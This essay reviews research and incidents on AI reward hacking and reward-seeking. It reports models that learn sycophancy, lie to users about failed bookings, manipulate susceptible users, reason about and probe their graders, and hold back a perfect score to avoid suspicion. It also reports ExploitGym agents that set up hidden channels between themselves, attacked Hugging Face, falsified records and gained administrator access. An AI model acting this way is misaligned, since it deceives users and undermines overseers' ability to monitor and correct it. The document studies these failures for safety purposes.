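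Until somebody does, the broken calls barely help to decide whether Cohen is right, because both he and Turner would expect a learner to repeat whatever spared it negative rewards. The episode shows that a commercial system can come to distort its own reward data during normal use, which removes one reassurance that recommenders seemed to offer. No one has reported that Composer did anything to keep the engineers from repairing the filter, and after the repair the same training process worked against the broken calls.

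### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking (raising the score without doing the job well) a bigger risk, but also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, but real users complain when their code doesn't work, so each attempted hack alerts developers to the problem.

This has some merit, since a programmer who receives a broken tool call instead of a repaired program will probably notice. But her complaint can affect training only if it gets through the same pipeline. Cursor's filter discarded the examples with broken calls, so her annoyance couldn't affect the weights. The engineers noticed the problem with clarifying questions by monitoring the editing rate. Users may have been irritated too, but Jackson and colleagues don't mention complaints.

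Developers also catch cheating in simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes artificial tasks in which the model had to rebuild a feature deleted from a program. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a missing interface. The engineers found these tricks with monitoring software, and no users were involved. Whether somebody checks behaviour against a measure that isn't part of the reward seems to matter most in all these cases.

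Cursor's argument also depends on users disliking the behaviour. A programmer can usually see whether her code runs, but someone who asks a chatbot for advice may like an answer that is bad for her, and her approval then makes the problem harder to detect.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

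OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, including ones to the model's memory and the freshness of its data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

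A made-up example shows how that can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a candid answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.6 higher. If the thumbs signal has weight $w$ and the main signal has weight $1-w$, the candid answer leads by

$$0.3(1-w)-0.6w=0.3-0.9w$$

At a weight of 0.3, the candid answer still scores 0.03 higher than the flattering one. At 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.06 higher, so training steadily pushes the model towards flattery. A small change in the weights can therefore reverse what the model learns, even though neither signal has changed.

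This was batch training. OpenAI trains an update, evaluates it and then releases it, so the model people used that April wasn't learning from their clicks in real time. That puts it further from the live loop than Composer, but user approval was still part of both the training reward and the A/B test that OpenAI used to decide on the release. The small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then and went ahead. The A/B test, which was the outer loop, couldn't catch the sycophancy because it relied on the same kind of approval that had helped cause it.

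The model could get thumbs-up ratings by flattering users, so it didn't need to change how ChatGPT counted them. A flattered user's thumbs-up accurately records what she thought at that moment, so the episode is another case of gaming a proxy, on a much larger scale than clickbait on a news page.

### Models that single out susceptible users

Five months before that update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when developers push this kind of training further. (Carroll also led the earlier simulations of recommenders that shift their users' preferences.) The researchers started with a small safety-trained model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and had other language models play the users. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and training then made responses with very good ratings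 more likely and those with very bad ratings less likely.

There were four kinds of conversation:

- In *therapy-talk*, the user wants to do something harmful, such as return to a drug, and likes to hear encouragement. The model learned to encourage it.
- In *booking-assistance*, the user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails where she can't see it. The model learned to tell her that the booking had worked.
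- In *action-advice*, the user is unsure whether to try something harmful and later rates the model according to how it felt. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made her much more likely to go ahead.
- In *political-questions*, the model learned to agree strongly with whatever view the user seemed to hold.

In therapy-talk, Williams and colleagues then made only some of the users susceptible, meaning that they rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. Even when just 2% were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from background information in the conversation. It gave them harmful encouragement and gave the other 98% appropriate advice.

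Even such a small minority can have this effect. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible and rate encouragement +1 and sound advice −1, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound advice averages 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96, and one that adapts to each user averages 1, a gain of only 0.04. But in a conversation with a susceptible user, the two responses differ by 2 points, and if the network can tell her apart from the others, their ratings do little to offset what it learns from hers. A contextual bandit learns a minority's taste in articles in the same way. Williams and colleagues point out that this kind of personalisation can look the same as a *backdoor*, a harmful behaviour that appears only when a particular cue is present.

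That makes the behavior hard to detect. The models trained when 2% of users were susceptible scored no worse than the original model on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, because those tests seldom contain the cue.

### Filters and subtler steering

One of the two remedies Williams and colleagues tried was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy-talk but improved scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

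The other was to have a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, veto harmful conversations before training. This helped in several cases. But in the booking-assistance task, the model stopped lying about the booking and learned to talk the user out of it, for example by asking whether she really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter had trouble recognising this as harmful.

The way samples were discarded probably explains part of this. Users gave bad ratings when the model admitted that the tool had failed, so training made honest answers less likely. The filter removed lies from the training data, so they were neither rewarded nor penalized. Gentle discouragement passed the filter and still earned good ratings, so training reinforced it most. Cursor had solved its version of the problem by using discarded examples as negative ones. Williams and colleagues tried that too, but it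 did not clearly outperform their other filters. A penalty works only on what the filter can catch, and a program can easily identify a broken tool call but not a manipulative remark about the weather.

The researchers also gave one trained model a private scratchpad to reason in before answering. It sometimes wrote openly about manipulating a user, but nearly always claimed that this was for the user's own good, even when that meant misreading the user's situation. The researchers call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", because training had rewarded the behaviour and the model then produced reasons to match. They warn that such text may not reflect what produces the answer. So if Composer had written down a reason for its broken calls, that wouldn't have proved that the reason came before the behaviour.

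No real people took part in the experiments, and Williams and colleagues concede that the action-advice set-up is unrealistic. Each conversation lasted only one or two turns. When the researchers tried to optimise over up to ten, training became unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much, which they attribute to their method. They found the same kinds of behaviour in Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. The results show what this sort of training can do to a language model if some users reward harmful answers, but not how many real users would do so.

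*Who's in Charge?* (2026) provides some evidence from real conversations in which an assistant might distort a user's view of reality, value judgements or actions. Exchanges with a moderate or severe potential for such distortion got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Where distortion seemed to have actually occurred, the share was still above average when it affected users' beliefs, but well below average when it affected their value judgements or actions. People may regret something they did more readily than they notice a false belief. A system that learned from these ratings would get some correction, but the least where users couldn't tell that anything was wrong. The data are correlational and don't show that training on ratings caused any of these exchanges.

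### Learning from what users write and change

Thumbs and acceptance rates reduce a person's reaction to one number. Several projects from 2026 use more of what she does.

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes code completion at the Chinese company Tencent. When the model suggests code, the system records the text just before and just after the gap, then waits until the programmer has finished working there. It treats the code that now fills the gap as the correct answer. Another language model trims this code to a suitable length, and the first model learns to produce it directly. The share of suggestions that programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%.

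This blocks the simplest form of Composer's trick. If the model produces a useless suggestion, the programmer writes her own code, and that code becomes the training target. But the model can still influence the target through a milder version of the feedback loop in performative prediction. If she accepts a mediocre suggestion because it is good enough, the system will treat it as correct, and the next version will learn to repeat it.

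*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses the user's next message to train a model. Models often improve an answer once they have read the user's reply to it, and the method trains the model towards the answer it would have given if it had already seen that reply. The researchers tested this on stored conversations from WildChat, a public collection. The model got better at following instructions without any ratings, but the people in those conversations never saw its new answers, so the test couldn't show whether it would learn to steer their replies.

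*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) presents a system that updates a personal agent while somebody uses it. The system learns from what follows each action, such as a reply, a correction, the output of a tool or a change on the screen. Some of these signals indicate how good the action was, and others indicate how it should have been different.

Tool outputs make the reward channel easier to reach, because an agent with a terminal can affect what the terminal prints. If a test fails, the agent can fix the program or edit the test, and a training process that receives only the word "passed" will reinforce either one. Designers can stop the agent from editing the tests, but they have to protect every other tool that supplies a signal too.

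The delay between action and reward is also growing. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect future agents to work in the background and return to the user only every few hours with finished work to judge. A single reward will then cover a long series of commands, and training can reinforce an early step that raises the reward only much later. The bandit in the earlier example never learned to edit its click counter because the edit took 20 unrewarded steps, but an agent that gets credit for a whole afternoon's work could learn such an edit.

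## Agents that reason about how they are scored

Cursor's published evidence doesn't show whether Composer understood the filter that discarded its broken tool calls. Other language models provide better evidence. They write about their *graders* (the programs or models that score their output) while they work, search for grading scripts, and behave differently when they learn that a grader rewards something else. A grader does the job that the click log and the reward formula do for a recommender. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which, as far as anyone has reported, the score never changed the model's weights. A click bandit, by contrast, learns from reward continually but has no information about where the reward comes from.

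### Signs of planning

Tampering alone doesn't show whether gradient pressure or planning produced it. Three further observations would point towards planning:

- The system succeeds on its first attempt in a new setting, with a scorer it has never met.
- It accepts a loss now for control later, like the planner that edited the click counter.
- It responds to being told that the reward channel has changed, before any new reward arrives.

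Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation. Training on many similar scorers can make a new one easy to handle. An outer loop can select for sacrificing present reward, as in Krueger and colleagues' simulations. A language model may react to news about a rule because the people whose writing it learned from would have reacted. The signs are most convincing when researchers know that training contained nothing similar, which they rarely know about a commercial model.

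### Telling a model that its grader has changed

The best evidence on how a model responds to such news comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. The paper defines *reward-seeking* as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that merely repeats whatever earned reward in the past doesn't count.

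They studied copies saved at four points of the reinforcement learning run behind o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before it had any safety training. The procedure was:

1. Invent two opposite worlds. In one, OpenAI's grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. In the other, the two swap preferences.
2. Have a language model write a large set of documents set in each world, such as memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents describe what each party prefers and never show an AI system acting on it.
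3. Train one copy of the model on each set by ordinary text prediction, with no reward.
4. Give both copies the same task and compare what they do.

In the main honesty test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, and then either keeps its word or breaks it to complete a programming task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Copy of the model | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
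|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents didn't teach it to lie. They changed its behaviour mainly when they said the grader rewarded honesty. No update had rewarded the model for honesty under the new rule, so a habit of finishing tasks can't easily explain the drop in promise-breaking. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern.

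The documents also had to mention the leadership because a model that reads only about the grader's taste may conclude that everybody shares it. In an early trial, the researchers trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership. It then read that EU law favored a certain coding style, inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law, and adopted the style. Giving the grader and the leadership conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

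Højmark and colleagues repeated the procedure with harmless matters of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. If $R_1$ is how often the model uses a style when the grader wants it and the other party doesn't, and $R_2$ is how often it does so when the preferences are the other way round, their measure is

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A rise from 1% to 5% is large on this scale, because the odds grow fivefold, and a rise from 50% to 54% is small. The differences in the promise test on the same scale are about 0.7 for the early copy and 4.2 for the late one.

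During training, the measure moved towards the grader on average across 14 coding tests, whether the other party was the user, the leadership or EU law. It changed much less when the documents set two of those other parties against each other. The late model was therefore probably not just better at remembering documents, since a better memory should have widened every gap. The shift towards the grader was clear on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

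All of this evidence comes from one training run and mostly short tasks, and the researchers had to adjust their documents a good deal before the method worked reliably. The evidence also shows only a modest kind of planning. The late model chose the action it predicted the grader would reward, but the test gave it no chance to take over the grader.

### What models write about their graders

A more direct method is to read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) does this for the same o3 run. It uses *metagaming* to mean reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario described in the task, as when a model asked to fill in a safety log reasons about how a program will mark its answer. Metagaming became more common during training, in tests of both alignment and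 ability. The model also searched more often for a grader it assumed existed.

The reasoning depended on what was at stake. In one test, the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, and its reasoning about being evaluated increased over the training run. It did not increase when the researchers reversed the rule, so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. So the model wasn't just repeating a phrase it had picked up.

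Safety training had uneven effects. On an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only slightly, from 62.1% of samples late in the run to 58.3% of samples from the released model. In the log test, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya don't yet know whether the model had started to behave well for better reasons or had stopped writing down the old ones. Metagaming seems to be rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of sampled internal conversations with OpenAI's coding tool Codex and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies.

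These rates measure what models write, which is an unreliable guide to why they act. In a test where the model can lie to a safety board about its survey answers, the model reasoned more about oversight as training went on, but its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it had started. On purpose-built tests by Højmark and colleagues, two o3 copies wrote about the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts but chose a final action aimed at the grader in 39 to 42%, so in at least some transcripts the model acted for the grader without mentioning it.

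Even explicit reasoning is hard to interpret. Late in training, o3 used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" for overseers, and in several tests it wrote "Redwood", the name of a safety research group, more often than "OpenAI". One commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* says the reasoning is so long and non-linear that it fits many mutually exclusive accounts of the model's motive. The model that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated user feedback posed a different problem because it wrote flattering reasons for manipulating people.

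Evidence from inside a network relies less on what a model says about graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's documentation for its model Claude Fable 5, which reports that the model has an internal representation of graders. When researchers suppressed that representation, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This makes it hard to dismiss all the talk of graders as irrelevant to behaviour, though it doesn't show whether the model values approval for its own sake or seeks it to protect some other goal.

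### The agents that investigated their scorer

In July 2026, OpenAI gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether an agent can use a specified weakness to break into a program. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. Roughly 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

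Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written and done. They conclude in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that the attack seemed motivated mainly by a wish to understand how the scorer worked, and less by a wish to steal answers.

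An agent proves that it has broken in by submitting a secret string, called a flag. The benchmark's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be broken into through the specified weakness, and many of the agents that sent messages had such a target. Within hours, the agents worked out how to compute the flags without breaking in. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark and concluded that the scorer would also check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained the wrong way, so they spent days looking for ways to fool that check.

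OpenAI hadn't implemented the transcript check, so it could not have rewarded or punished anything in this test. According to Wijk and colleagues, an agent could have got a perfect score by submitting the computed flag. Yet reading about the check redirected hundreds of agents, which is some of the best evidence that they were acting on a model of the scorer.

The researchers had another AI model label the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer. It classified around 60% as mainly trying to understand or reach the scorer, and roughly 30% as mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. The researchers didn't check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help and hoped to find something useful.

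### Experiments on the scorer

Cohen's imaginary agent holds a sheet of paper in front of a camera to find out where its reward comes from. Some of the ExploitGym agents ran similar experiments. An agent's run ends when it submits its answer, so it normally can't watch the scorer run. One agent realised that it could leave behind a small program that would tell the other agents about the scorer. Several agents did this, and at least one of their programs sent back part of the command that started the scorer.

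The agent that proposed the idea decided against its own, more ambitious version. It estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might have a more than 20% chance of spoiling its task, so it deleted the program minutes before submitting. Deciding whether to run Cohen's experiment involves the same kind of comparison, between its downside and its expected gain.

Other agents accepted the risk and volunteered to shut down their own target program to see whether an easier copy would replace it, although they would almost certainly fail the task if none did. Two facts complicate reading this as accepting a loss now for control later. First, the agent often had little to lose, because it was near the end of its budget or believed that the scorer would reject it anyway. One that still had a large budget wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Second,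 the benefit went to other agents, while Cohen's agent makes sacrifices to secure its own future reward. In the transcripts, agents mention helping "peers" and "the collective", and someone at OpenAI told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases.

Højmark and colleagues cite a smaller sacrifice from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Cohen predicts this sort of caution from a far-sighted agent, though a model could also have learned it from stories about human cheats.

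It is less clear that the ExploitGym agents succeeded on a first attempt in a new setting. They computed the flags quickly, but most of their larger schemes failed repeatedly. The setting may also not have been new, since researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been improvising message boards since at least May. The investigation's scope did not include how training had produced the behaviour.

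### Continuing reward and a model of the scorer

These agents differ from recommenders in whether reward keeps changing the system while people use it, and in whether the system models the process that scores it.

| | Doesn't model its scoring | Models its scoring |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward keeps changing the weights in use** | MSN's bandit and Facebook's notification system: no known action on the scorer | No clear public case |
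| **Reward doesn't change the weights in use** | A recommender with frozen weights: no known action on the scorer | Late o3 copies and the ExploitGym agents: act on beliefs about the scorer |

Composer belongs in the top row, but the published evidence doesn't show which column it belongs in. The right-hand side of the table relies on official descriptions of what was running. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) places the incident in internal cybersecurity evaluations, which would normally not change the weights. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noticed that OpenAI's timeline begins on 7 May with a *training* run, and that its presentation mentions a reward signal. If the early message boards appeared during training, some of the relevant behaviour developed while the agents were still receiving reward.

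Bandits show that continuing reward isn't sufficient for a system to act on its scorer, but this is a weak conclusion because Cohen never argued that it was. The table doesn't show that continuing reward is unnecessary.

The bottom right cell supports the claim that continuing reward isn't necessary, if "reward" means updates to the weights. The ExploitGym agents became interested in the scorer without any such updates. But they expected a score at the end of the run, and that expectation shaped almost everything they did. An agent that didn't expect a score might have shown no such interest. The evidence therefore fits the narrower claim that a system can act on its scorer because it expects a score, even if that score will never be used to train it.

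### What past training may have left behind

The agents' expectations probably came from past reward. The effect of the grader's supposed preference on promise-breaking grew from 16 points in the early copy of o3 to 78 in the late one. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a related result, in which a model came to favour hints about reward over direct instructions during capability training. OpenAI's own account of July also supports this explanation. Its list of contributing patterns, quoted in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, begins with reward hacking and persistence on tasks that seem impossible.

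Redwood Research provided a more controlled case by training two open-weight models on coding tasks and rewarding any solution that passed the tests. Both models learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues applied their procedure to these models, using documents that mentioned only coding style. In one coding evaluation, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the version that had learned to edit tests. For Kimi K2.5, the corresponding shifts were 2 and 15 points.

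Gradient pressure and planning can both help explain the same behavior. Training updates that reinforce a crude trick can also strengthen a more general tendency to work out what a grader rewards, which the system can then apply to a grader it has never seen. Signs of planning help explain a particular act, but they don't show how the system acquired the disposition behind it.

Turner objects that training on reward need not produce an agent that cares about reward. That is true, but training seems to have made o3 increasingly follow its grader. It remains unclear whether o3 cared about the grader's approval in Cohen's sense. Freezing such a model's weights wouldn't stop it from attending to scorers.

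A model's interest in the grader doesn't always lead to tampering either. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that observed successful reward hacking stayed very low across all training environments during the part of the o3 run in which metagaming increased. Perhaps doing the task was usually the easiest way to satisfy the grader, or perhaps the model had few opportunities to hack the reward, whereas Redwood's models had an easy one and learned to use it.

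### Access without lasting control

Højmark and colleagues suggest that a reward-seeker might eventually try to seize its reward, which requires more than studying or deceiving a scorer. They cite *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* by Denison and colleagues (2024), an early study of reward tampering in language models, but their own experiments don't test for seizure.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the July agents eventually gained administrator-level access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. In a separate test, another model found access material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. Access could therefore outlast the agents that first obtained it, which is a worrying step towards lasting control.

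Yet there is no public evidence that any of this gave the agents lasting control of their scores. By 13 July, when METR's study period ended, they had found no general way to fool the scorer they imagined. About 7% of the transcripts contained falsified records of the agents' own actions, but the ones investigators found were small, obvious tests. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, one remaining agent thought the service was overloaded and decided to wait, while another told the rest that its credential no longer worked.

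The agents' passivity is weak evidence against Cohen, who could reply that an agent with no chance of winning shouldn't resist. But he predicts that a capable agent would take resources *to protect* its reward, and these agents mostly took resources to look for information. The closest they came to defending a reward was when two agents, which had put an altered target program into a shared store, each agreed to keep checking that the other's copy was still there and to restore it if someone removed or replaced it. The altered program was meant to earn them a passing score eventually, but the investigators never saw the system use such a file in place of the real target.
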